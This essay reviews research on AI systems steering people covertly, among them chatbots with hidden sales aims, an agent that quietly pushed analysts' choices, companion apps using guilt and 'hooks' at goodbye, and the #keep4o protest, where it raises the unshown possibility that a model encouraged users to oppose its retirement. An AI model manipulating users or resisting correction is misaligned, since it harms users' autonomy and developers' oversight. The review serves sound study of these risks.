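Much of the sceptics' case is about persuaders who have to find an audience. But users of an AI assistant start the conversation themselves and want an answer. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the companies that run them largely avoid the problem of getting people's attention and the cost of reaching them.

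Settled views are also less of an obstacle because people often ask an assistant about things on which they have none, such as which dishwasher to buy. This may be why Gemini did best in finance, where it was helping people with unfamiliar investments, although the comparison between subjects is rough.

It also matters less that the effect of persuasion fades, because a daily assistant can make the same case again next week and many decisions happen only once. Someone who buys Brand A today will still own it in ten months, whatever they think of it by then, and people can't take back what they have disclosed. No one has tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, strengthen it or merely annoy people.

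The weak results for personalization may not carry over to assistants either, because the models in those tests knew only a few facts about each person, while an assistant may have years of conversations to draw on. It may not have to coax the information out of people, since users already share medical records and payslips with chatbots, according to research that Zhan and colleagues cite. The small effects found so far therefore can't be taken as an upper limit, though this doesn't show that richer profiles would make an assistant much more persuasive.

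Other objections still hold. Researchers have not yet shown that an AI can persuade someone to make a large or recurring donation, and users' familiarity with an assistant isn't evidence that it can. Users also hear from friends, journalists and other companies, so the harm depends on which sources the assistant replaces. Much advertising and political advocacy is already selective or misleading, and a biased assistant could conceivably be more accurate than the source its user would otherwise have consulted.

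The most important remaining objection is that most of these experiments tested open argument, in which a chatbot made a long and obvious case for one side. An AI that steers users covertly can't easily do that, because hundreds of words praising Brand A would give it away. The experimental AI still moved people by nearly ten points when it was limited to human speed and messages of about fifty words. But it had six exchanges on a single issue, and a user who only wanted a dishwasher would probably wonder why the assistant kept arguing for one brand.

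## Do people notice when an AI system is steering them?

Most people don't notice. In experiments where researchers gave an assistant a hidden aim, only a minority of users reported anything suspicious, and most called the assistant helpful. An assistant that hides its aim can't argue as forcefully as one that argues openly, but it can still influence people a great deal.

It is hard to measure whether people notice an AI system steering them. Carroll and colleagues warned that asking people whether a system influenced them can put the idea into their heads. But if nobody asks, people may not mention their suspicions. Researchers have tried both methods, and the first overestimates how many people notice while the second underestimates it.

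### Bad advice that people called helpful

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave each of 233 people one of three advisers, all built on GPT-4o. Each participant worked through three invented situations. Some dealt with purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss drug, an online clothes shop) and others with emotional troubles (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend, criticism at work). Each situation had one good option and three bad ones. For the purchases, the bad options were a product that looked like a typical online scam, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but a subscription that made it cost more in the end. Participants rated the options, talked to their adviser, then rated them again.

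The neutral adviser was instructed to act in the user's interest. The second adviser had a hidden target, one of the bad options. It was promised 100 points for steering the user to that option, 50 for another bad option and none for the good one. The third adviser had the same target plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

In the purchase decisions, people switched to a bad option in 61% of cases with the second adviser and 60% with the third. The rate was much lower with the neutral adviser, though the paper gives it as 28% in the results and 36% in the abstract. In the emotional situations, the rate was 42% with each manipulative adviser and 13% with the neutral one. People switched to the good option in only about 5% of purchase decisions after talking to a manipulative adviser, compared with 32% after talking to the neutral one.

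Yet most people found their adviser helpful. For purchases, 98% of those who talked to the neutral adviser called it helpful, compared with 87% for the second adviser and 79% for the third. For emotional troubles, almost as many people called the second adviser helpful (86%) as the neutral one (87%).

People can find an adviser helpful and still suspect it of ulterior motives, so a high helpfulness score doesn't prove that nobody noticed the steering. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about ulterior motives, but some participants mentioned them anyway. In the purchases, 13% of people with the second adviser and 29% with the third did so, compared with none with the neutral adviser. These are minimum figures for suspicion, because others may have been suspicious without writing it down. In the emotional situations, the shares were 8% and 10%, too close to the neutral adviser's 2.5% to rule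 out chance.

The list of tactics seems to have made the adviser easier to catch without making its bad advice more effective. This fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding that manipulative tactics are only weakly linked to influence. But each group had only about 40 people, so the difference between 13% and 29% is about six people.

The participants had nothing at stake and were playing someone else with a ready-made question. The products had no brand names to check, and nobody had to take the weight-loss drug. People might be more careful with their own money and health. Some participants also ended up with a worse choice after advice from the neutral adviser, so only the difference between the advisers' results is evidence of steering.

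### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers browsed a real Kindle catalogue and picked a book to receive afterwards. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone picking blindly would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time.

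Some participants used an ordinary search engine that pushed sponsored books toward the top of its results. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One of the chatbot's four versions showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. The other three had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books and differed only in how open they were about it.

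| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot instructed to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

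Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, but instructing the models to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The five models did not differ significantly.

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. Low scores came mainly from people who noticed none. Only 22% of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, as did 15% of those who talked to the version that hid its intent.

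People who reported bias in the persuading chatbot were usually right, since 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Among people who reported bias in the search engine, 24% of the books named were sponsored, hardly better than guessing. The question therefore prompted some people to report bias they probably hadn't noticed, so the true detection rates may be even lower.

The last row of the table shows how much less persuasive an assistant is when it hides its intent. The persuading chatbot beat blind choice by about 41 points, while the version that hid its intent beat blind choice by about 21, roughly half the effect. An operator might still hide the intent if users who notice the steering tend to leave.

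The shoppers probably lost very little. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books should have been as good on average as the rest. The researchers also offered each shopper $1 in place of the book they had picked, and the share who kept the book (30–39%) did not differ significantly between the groups. When the researchers repeated the offer after revealing which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 1 point, which could be chance, in the search group.

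Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real conviction, not just compliance. That may be right, but most people preferred a dollar to the book, so few of them can have cared much which book it was. The experiment shows that an assistant can redirect small choices without most people noticing. It doesn't test whether they would notice if the sponsored product were clearly worse.

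### Experts and the coin flip

Professionals who will put their names to an analysis have more reason to be on guard than readers choosing an e-book, who have little. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports an experiment that casts doubt on the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) is based on this experiment.

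The 50 participants were analysts with experience in causal inference, which means working out from data what causes what. They spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended either expanding the programme or closing it.

In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysts had to make four choices with no single right answer before making their final recommendation: whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, which statistical method to use for the comparison, whether to cover all the member farms or only those enrolled in the programme, and whether to weight every farm equally or give big producers more weight. A coin flip decided which option the AI agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation, and the analysts didn't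 know this. The agent's hidden instructions were to make the best honest case for its side, falsify nothing, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

For each of the four analytical choices, a coin flip decided which side the agent took. The analysts chose that side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the agent disagreed with an analyst who had already taken a side, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

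The direct effect on the final recommendation was much weaker, at 17 points. If the agent's leaning had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time, so the result isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. With 50 people, it is hard to tell a modest effect from none.

The smaller analytical choices may have affected the recommendation more than the agent's openly stated view did. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips on those choices, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. The improvement amounts to about ten people, so the result needs replication. But it makes sense that whoever influences what gets measured, and how, also influences the conclusion.

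#### What the analysts said afterwards

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Six of the 50 guessed that the experiment was about AI's influence on decisions, and none suspected the coin flips, according to *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026). *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

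Wright concludes that the analysts were "apparently completely unconsciously" presenting Claude's reasoning as their own. That goes further than the evidence. An analyst asked why they measured crops per hectare would naturally give reasons for using that measure, whoever first suggested it. People also repeat a colleague's good argument without naming the colleague. Every analyst in the experiment worked with an AI agent that had a leaning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have given a human more credit. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Turner concludes more narrowly, and it seems rightly, that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

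#### Was it manipulation?

This case is not clearly social engineering. The agent told the truth, both options were defensible, and the analysts could inspect its reasons and had the training to reject them. This looks more like deference to an honest advocate than being fooled by a con artist. It resembles the case of the assistant that argues soundly for Brand A without mentioning that it was instructed to prefer that brand. It still counts as covert steering, because nobody told the analysts that the agent had a side.

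The agent was arguably less innocent than this suggests, since it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. A lawyer in court also leaves out the case for the other side, but everyone there knows which side hired the lawyer, whereas the analysts probably thought the agent was simply assisting them.

KIberblick reports that the agent favored certain options even when the researchers assigned it no leaning, choosing the same five in 91% of runs. In the experiment, coin flips determined the agent's leaning, so it pushed different analysts in different directions. In ordinary use, the same model would push them all the same way. A hundred analysts might then reach the same conclusion because they had the same assistant, and their agreement would look independent to anyone reading their reports.

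The experiment was also limited to one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Wright suggests that experienced farmers might have been less willing to follow the agent. Just under a third of the participants had two years of professional experience or less. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started, although registration is meant to stop researchers from adjusting their analysis once they have seen results. An effect of 72 points is too large for this to matter much, but it is another reason not to rely on the borderline result for the final recommendation.

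Since both options were always defensible, the 86% figure also isn't evidence that experts would follow an agent into a mistake. There is better evidence about ordinary investors. The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. One fund was always cheaper overall, and participants earned more if they chose it. Without advice, 64% picked the cheaper fund. The share was 87% among people whose chatbot recommended it and 34% among those whose chatbot recommended the other fund.

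People who chose to invest larger sums tended to know more about finance, and more than 87% of them answered correctly without advice. When a chatbot misled them, fewer than half did. Many of these people could have worked out the answer themselves, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain their mistakes.

### The Reddit experiment

In all these experiments, people knew they were talking to an AI, but the people who encountered the University of Zurich's AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView did not. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months, ending in early 2025. For some comments, another model first guessed the person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to them. The researchers said in a draft of their results that no user had raised the concern that an AI was writing the comments.

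This is suggestive, but weaker evidence than it sounds. The forum forbids users from accusing one another of arguing in bad faith, so anyone who was suspicious had a reason not to say so publicly. Noticing that a stranger online is an AI is also a different task from noticing that one's own assistant has an agenda.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment privately in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, and in late April they posted about the experiment on the forum. They objected that nobody had consented to take part and that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content. Besides the trauma counsellor, the accounts posed as a survivor of sexual assault and as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. These false identities made the experiment worse, because people thought they were reading about someone's real life when the stories were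 invented to change their minds. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same forum using old posts, without experimenting on anyone.

The researchers replied that asking for consent would have spoiled the test, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the public needed to know what malicious users could do. The first point applies to most research on covert influence. Sabour and colleagues also hid their advisers' aims, but their participants had agreed to be in a study, faced only hypothetical situations, and learned the truth at the end. The Zurich team could have kept more of these protections, though the test would have been somewhat less realistic. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

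### Why people miss it

People miss steering partly because they trust the adviser. They discount what an advertiser says because they know it wants to sell something, but Sabour and colleagues suggest that they treat an AI's advice as objective, especially when numbers are involved. That would explain why the AI advisers in their study did more harm to decisions about purchases than to decisions about emotional problems. In their data, people who trusted AI more also made somewhat worse purchases, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The University of Bayreuth researchers found that AI influenced people more than human financial advisers did, whether the advice was good or bad. That fits the idea that people trust AI, but they may also have found its explanations clearer.

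People also don't see the alternatives. In 77% of the decisions in the analysts' experiment, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or proposal presented, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about other options. Checking the work for errors wouldn't have helped, because the code ran and the method was respectable, but the agent hadn't presented the other respectable method.

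When advice is honest but one-sided, a single conversation may not contain any sign of steering. Suppose one agent recommends crops per hectare because it weighed both options and preferred that one, and another recommends it because a coin landed heads. They could write exactly the same message. The researchers could see the difference only because they compared many conversations and knew how the coin had landed. A user has one conversation and doesn't know about the coin, so failing to notice the steering isn't carelessness.

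Research by Tomaino suggests that people argue back less against an AI than against a person, so they may let a weak argument from an AI pass when they would challenge the same argument from a salesperson. People can resist when they have a reason to. Smith and colleagues found 16 different ways of responding and pushing back in 1,927 messages that people wrote to a manipulative chatbot.

Some steering is easy to spot. Smith and colleagues first tested their manipulative chatbot on 12 volunteers, who often recognised what it was doing without any help, so the researchers had to make it subtler for the main experiment. One volunteer partly noticed the steering and described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how."

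### Labels and warnings

In the book experiment, telling people about the promotion did not undo the chatbot's influence. One group was warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. The share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which could be chance, though the standard errors are also compatible with a true drop of as much as 12 points. Even a drop that large would leave the share well above the 27% who chose a sponsored book when the chatbot described the books neutrally.

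The detection score in this group was only 35%, even though the researchers had told everyone about the promotion and labeled the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't connect sponsorship with bias. If so, people saw the labels and still thought the chatbot's recommendation was fair. They may also have decided that a sponsored book was fine, which would be reasonable when the sponsored books were as good as the others.

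That defence doesn't apply to the fund experiment, where one choice was objectively worse. Some participants used a chatbot presented as a "bank AI", and the researchers told them that the bank might profit from their choice. This did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. Among people investing smaller sums, good advice from the bank's chatbot produced more correct choices than the same advice from a neutral chatbot (85% compared with 74%). Perhaps the word "bank" suggested expertise as well as a conflict of interest.

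People learn from this kind of disclosure that the adviser has an interest, but they still have to guess how much it has affected the advice. Someone who needs help comparing two fee schedules doesn't know what to do when told that the helper is biased. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure backfired, for instance by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

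The evidence so far gives little reason to think that labels will protect people from being steered, but labels still have some value. They roughly doubled the detection score in the book experiment, and people have a fair claim to know who is paying for their advice, whether or not it changes what they buy.

### Pointing out the tactics

A more detailed kind of disclosure has worked much better in its one large test. DISARM, an interface built by Smith and colleagues, marks individual messages as manipulative during the conversation. Users can open a marked message to see which words are suspect, what tactic they belong to, how that tactic works and what hidden aim it may serve. DISARM cut users' movement toward the chatbot's aim by 78%. Users who had it also rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable.

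The volunteers in the early trials liked short tags attached to messages. They mostly ignored a side panel that listed every tactic and aim found so far, because it was too much to read during a conversation, and the researchers removed it.

The explanation may have worked where labels didn't because it appears at the moment of influence and concerns a particular sentence, so the user knows what to discount. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The DISARM chatbot had a harmful aim, while the sponsored books were harmless, and it is easier to talk people out of something bad for them. The DISARM experiment also measured beliefs, whereas the other two measured choices. Nobody has yet compared a label with a full explanation in the same experiment.

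All the participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment couldn't show whether the interface would raise false alarms and make people distrust a good one. Smith and colleagues recognise that poorly calibrated warnings can do this. An interface designed to detect manipulative tactics would also have little to mark in the honest, one-sided advice the analysts received.

Making the alternatives visible may help more against that kind of steering. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents should give the best argument for each option, or ask what the user thinks before offering a view. KIberblick advises people to write down which way they lean before they consult the agent, so that the first anchor is their own. These ideas are sensible and easy to try, but the experiment didn't test them. *Just Ask for a Table* provides the closest evidence. It found that a short request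 from the user removed a sponsor's advantage in nearly every case. However, this depends on the user thinking to ask, which the analysts didn't do 39% of the time.

### Predicting who will change their mind

A company or regulator could also look for steering in the conversations, without relying on users to notice it. Shen and colleagues tested how well this works. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example on whether to start investing. Some versions of the chatbot had no hidden aim, some had a benevolent one, and some had a harmful one, such as selling something or making the user dependent on the chatbot. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as that it is generally good to invest more money even when the risk is high.

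The researchers then applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. The methods' scores did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed.

So Shen and colleagues asked language models to predict the change in belief directly. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was about 0.3 to 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation the predictions account for, about 9% to 25%. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little.

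Such predictions are reliable enough to help a reviewer decide which of a million conversations to read first, but not to tell a particular user that the assistant has just changed their mind. A large predicted change also isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because good explanations change minds too. Persuaders can use the same kind of tool, as Hackenburg and colleagues did to pick their chatbot's replies.

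## Does attachment to a chatbot make its user easier to steer?

In nearly all the experiments so far, people met the chatbot only minutes before it tried to influence them. Many real users have talked to theirs for months, and some have grown fond of it. Experiments haven't yet confirmed that this fondness makes users easier to steer, though it seems obvious that it would, because people take advice from friends that they wouldn't take from a salesperson. A friendly chatbot can make people attached to it within a month, but the few studies that bear on persuasion are small or brief, and they disagree.

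*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes a situation in which users trust an AI agent that appears supportive while it pursues goals that conflict with theirs. The possible harms it lists include covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance. The paper doesn't show how common the problem is. The dilemma also requires only trust, so it applies even to the dishwasher assistant, to which users have no emotional attachment. It remains an open question whether an emotional bond makes users easier to steer than the trust they already place in a useful tool.

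### Is the bond parasocial?

The word "parasocial" comes from a 1956 paper by Donald Horton and Richard Wohl about radio and television. They noticed that audiences felt they personally knew performers who had never heard of them. One of their examples was *Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme whose host spoke to each listener as if he were her boyfriend. Listeners wrote in to propose marriage. Horton and Wohl described such relationships as one-sided, controlled by the performer and incapable of mutual development.

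A chatbot fits only part of that description. The host of *Lonesome Gal* couldn't hear her listeners, whereas a chatbot answers what the user says and may bring it up again next week. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, treats the bond as a distinct, relationship-like form and not merely a substitute for friendship or therapy. The teenagers negotiated their companion's personality and boundaries, and took software changes as changes to the relationship.

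"Parasocial" still seems a reasonable word, because the company controls the relationship as a performer does. It can change a companion's personality overnight, and the user has no say. The bond can also be strong. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute lists four markers that psychologists use to recognise attachment: staying close to someone, distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to face the world. Julian De Freitas, who studies companion apps at Harvard Business School, argues that users of AI companions show all four. One of the studies behind this claim had only 14 participants, so it is better evidence that such bonds exist than of how common they are.

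### How a bond could become leverage

Several ordinary chatbot features help build attachment, and each could give an operator some leverage over the user. Warmth can make advice feel like a friend's, so the user checks it less. Memory gives the relationship a history and leaves the operator a record of what the user wants and fears. If the chatbot is always available, the user may ask it before asking a friend who would disagree. When a chatbot shares personal details about "itself", users may confide in return. People similarly trusted the sympathetic chatbot that Zhan and colleagues built to collect personal information.

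Attachment can also steer a user through fear of loss, which doesn't depend on trust. A user who dreads losing a chatbot companion might pay, keep talking or give in to it without believing what it says.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed people into talking longer, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship. Some begged for love or started unwanted sexual exchanges, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker call these "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. A user may find a partner's suicide threat much harder to ignore than a pop-up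 asking them to stay. The interviews show that some companions apply this kind of pressure, but not how often, because participants were recruited through online forums and by contacting people who had posted about their companions.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

The best evidence on how attachment forms comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team, from Oxford and AISI, ran two randomized trials with British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and then answered more questions roughly a month later.

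The researchers wanted to vary the chatbot's friendliness as precisely as a pharmacologist varies a dose, so they changed the model from the inside. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. The team trained a steering vector, another list of numbers that makes friend-like replies more likely when added to the activations and less likely when subtracted. (The name refers to steering the model, not the user.) At one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, they replaced the activations h with

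h + λv

where v is the vector and λ is the dose. They used five doses, from −1 to +1. At +1 the model expressed feelings, claimed to have lived through things and showed a keen interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. A prompt could have produced similar personas, but users can often talk a model out of its prompt. In simulated tests, requests to change style moved prompted models by about four points on a ten-point scale and hardly affected a strongly steered one.

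Each participant was randomly assigned a dose, a topic (personal matters or British politics), and a model that either could or could not remember earlier conversations. The table shows how much higher participants scored, on scales from 0 to 100, with the two friendlier versions than with the two colder ones.

| What participants reported | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 |
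| Feeling understood by it and connected to it | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Finding it helpful | 0.2 (could be chance) |

Attachment was strongest at a dose of +0.5. The friendliest version put people off a little, perhaps because claims of a personal life sound odd from a machine. An operator who wanted attached users would therefore do best with moderate warmth. Ordinary assistants weren't far from that level. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on the same scale, and the median for models released in 2025 was about +0.28.

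Memory had surprisingly little effect, making the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend but leaving most other measures unchanged. Even among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a friendlier version rated it 13 points more personalised to them, so warmth alone apparently gives people some of the feeling of being known.

People's comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, and warmth raised it by less than three points. So an operator can learn much about a user's private life without first building a bond.

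#### Wanting it more, liking it less

Over the month, people's enjoyment and their attachment moved in different directions. In the first session, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with the friendlier versions. Addiction researchers make the same distinction between liking something and wanting it.

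Over time, 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more but liked it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one additional person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a friendlier version instead of a colder one. When they compare friendly chatbots that discuss personal matters with cold ones that discuss politics, the estimate is one additional person for every 11.

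"Dependency" is a strong word for this, since the researchers sorted people mainly by the direction of their trends, and a small change could put someone in the group. Much of the sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something they enjoy without being dependent on it. Another 45% came to both like and want the chatbot more, as one would expect of people who were simply enjoying it.

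At the end of the study, participants could leave immediately or spend some unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% chose to say goodbye, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had used it once. However, the friendlier versions didn't get more goodbyes on average than the colder ones, so manners or habit may explain part of this.

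### Loneliness and wellbeing

Some leverage over users might be acceptable if companions reliably made them happier, and there is some evidence that companions help with loneliness. In earlier work by De Freitas and colleagues, people who talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day over a week felt less lonely, largely because they felt heard. Kirk and colleagues also cite a study of students who said that a companion chatbot had eased their loneliness and, in some cases, their suicidal thoughts.

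In the month-long trial, people felt better right after talking to a friendlier version of the chatbot, but this effect faded over the weeks. By the end, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had used a colder version. The emotional health of those who had discussed personal matters was 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of those who had discussed politics, a difference too small for most people to notice.

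These results are more compatible than they seem. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of the public, most of whom presumably weren't very lonely at the start. Everyone in the main trial talked to an AI every weekday, so the trial compared a warm chatbot with a cold one. A lonely person who would otherwise spend the evening alone might well benefit more from a warm chatbot.

In 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it most each day tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they spent less time with other people. But the researchers didn't assign how much people used it, and lonely people may have had more reason to talk to a chatbot. A linked study of ordinary ChatGPT use found that emotional conversations were concentrated among a small group of users, so averages across all users can hide most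 of the harm and most of the benefit.

### What happens when the user says goodbye

Companies that earn money from subscriptions or advertising have a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment when a user tries to leave. In logs from three chatbots, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, and long conversations were more likely to contain one. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still respond.

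The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to chat like a person. After four exchanges it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. Their abstract nevertheless describes these farewells as real. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

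Flourish shows that a companion app can let users say goodbye without pressing them to stay. The other results don't show that the companies deliberately designed their apps to cling to users. Several of these apps offer huge numbers of characters, many created by users, and a possessive character may object to a goodbye because that is its role. The effect on the user is much the same, and the company still earns money from the extra minutes.

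De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received a randomly assigned reply. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Time stayed after goodbye | Intention to quit |
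|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Neglect ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |

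People stayed longer after every manipulative reply, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The hook made them curious, while some of the other replies made them angry, and they wrote back to complain. Many were just being polite. One participant, whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave.

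The hook kept people longest. They recognised it as somewhat manipulative, but were no more likely to want to quit the app than after a neutral goodbye. Crude guilt may lose companies customers, but they have little commercial reason to avoid the hook, which works best. This is one argument for the laws on companion chatbots that some legislatures have passed.

An extra minute and a half is a small effect, though, and participants said goodbye only because the researchers had told them to. It is also unclear whether such replies bring people back the next day, which matters more to a company than prolonging a single conversation.

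The experiment doesn't show that attachment gives an app more power over its user, either. Participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and in a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. These tactics imitate how people behave in a relationship, and users respond to them even when there isn't much of a relationship. Guilt didn't explain the results. De Freitas and colleagues had expected that, since guilt usually requires some closeness, and they think it might work better on people with a long history with their companion.

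### The fight to keep GPT-4o

Attachment can also give users a reason to defend a model against its developer. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth and, since that spring, for its flattery. Thousands of users protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back as an option within days. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would end outside developers' access to GPT-4o that February, and users campaigned under the same hashtag.

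*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and some posts did both. People wrote that they were grieving or hadn't had a chance to say goodbye. One user had named the model Rui and insisted that Rui couldn't exist without GPT-4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning".

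The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag aren't typical users. Still, the protest had consequences. If users will mourn a model in public, it becomes harder for its developer to withdraw it for any reason, including safety, or to retrain it because it flatters people. Attachment can have this effect without anyone planning it.

One researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* warns that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users to oppose its retirement. That could mean that people grew fond of GPT-4o and defended it on their own initiative, or that the model encouraged them, for instance by telling them that it was afraid of deletion or suggesting that they write to OpenAI. The second possibility would be much more alarming, since the model would be helping to prevent its developer from correcting it. But the evidence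 from these studies covers only users' public posts. To find out what GPT-4o urged, researchers would need to read the private conversations that came before the posts and check who raised the subject of protest.

Attachment doesn't fully explain OpenAI's reversal, either. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of about 57,000 posts. Around 15% dealt with users' experiences of GPT-4o, and about as many with OpenAI's response and whether people could trust the company. Another 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. Among the posts Lai studied, those that complained about losing the choice of model often mentioned rights too, but they didn't mention grief noticeably more than other posts did. Some of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change. More notice and a period when both the old and new models were available might have reduced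 that anger, even if users had stayed just as attached.

#### Whose choice is it?

Many of these users would object to being in a report on manipulation. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests reading the protest as grief rather than as a rational assessment of what the new model could do. That reading would understandably annoy someone who had built a business around GPT-4o, and it can annoy people who are grieving too. Someone who finds a chatbot comforting and misses it when it goes hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

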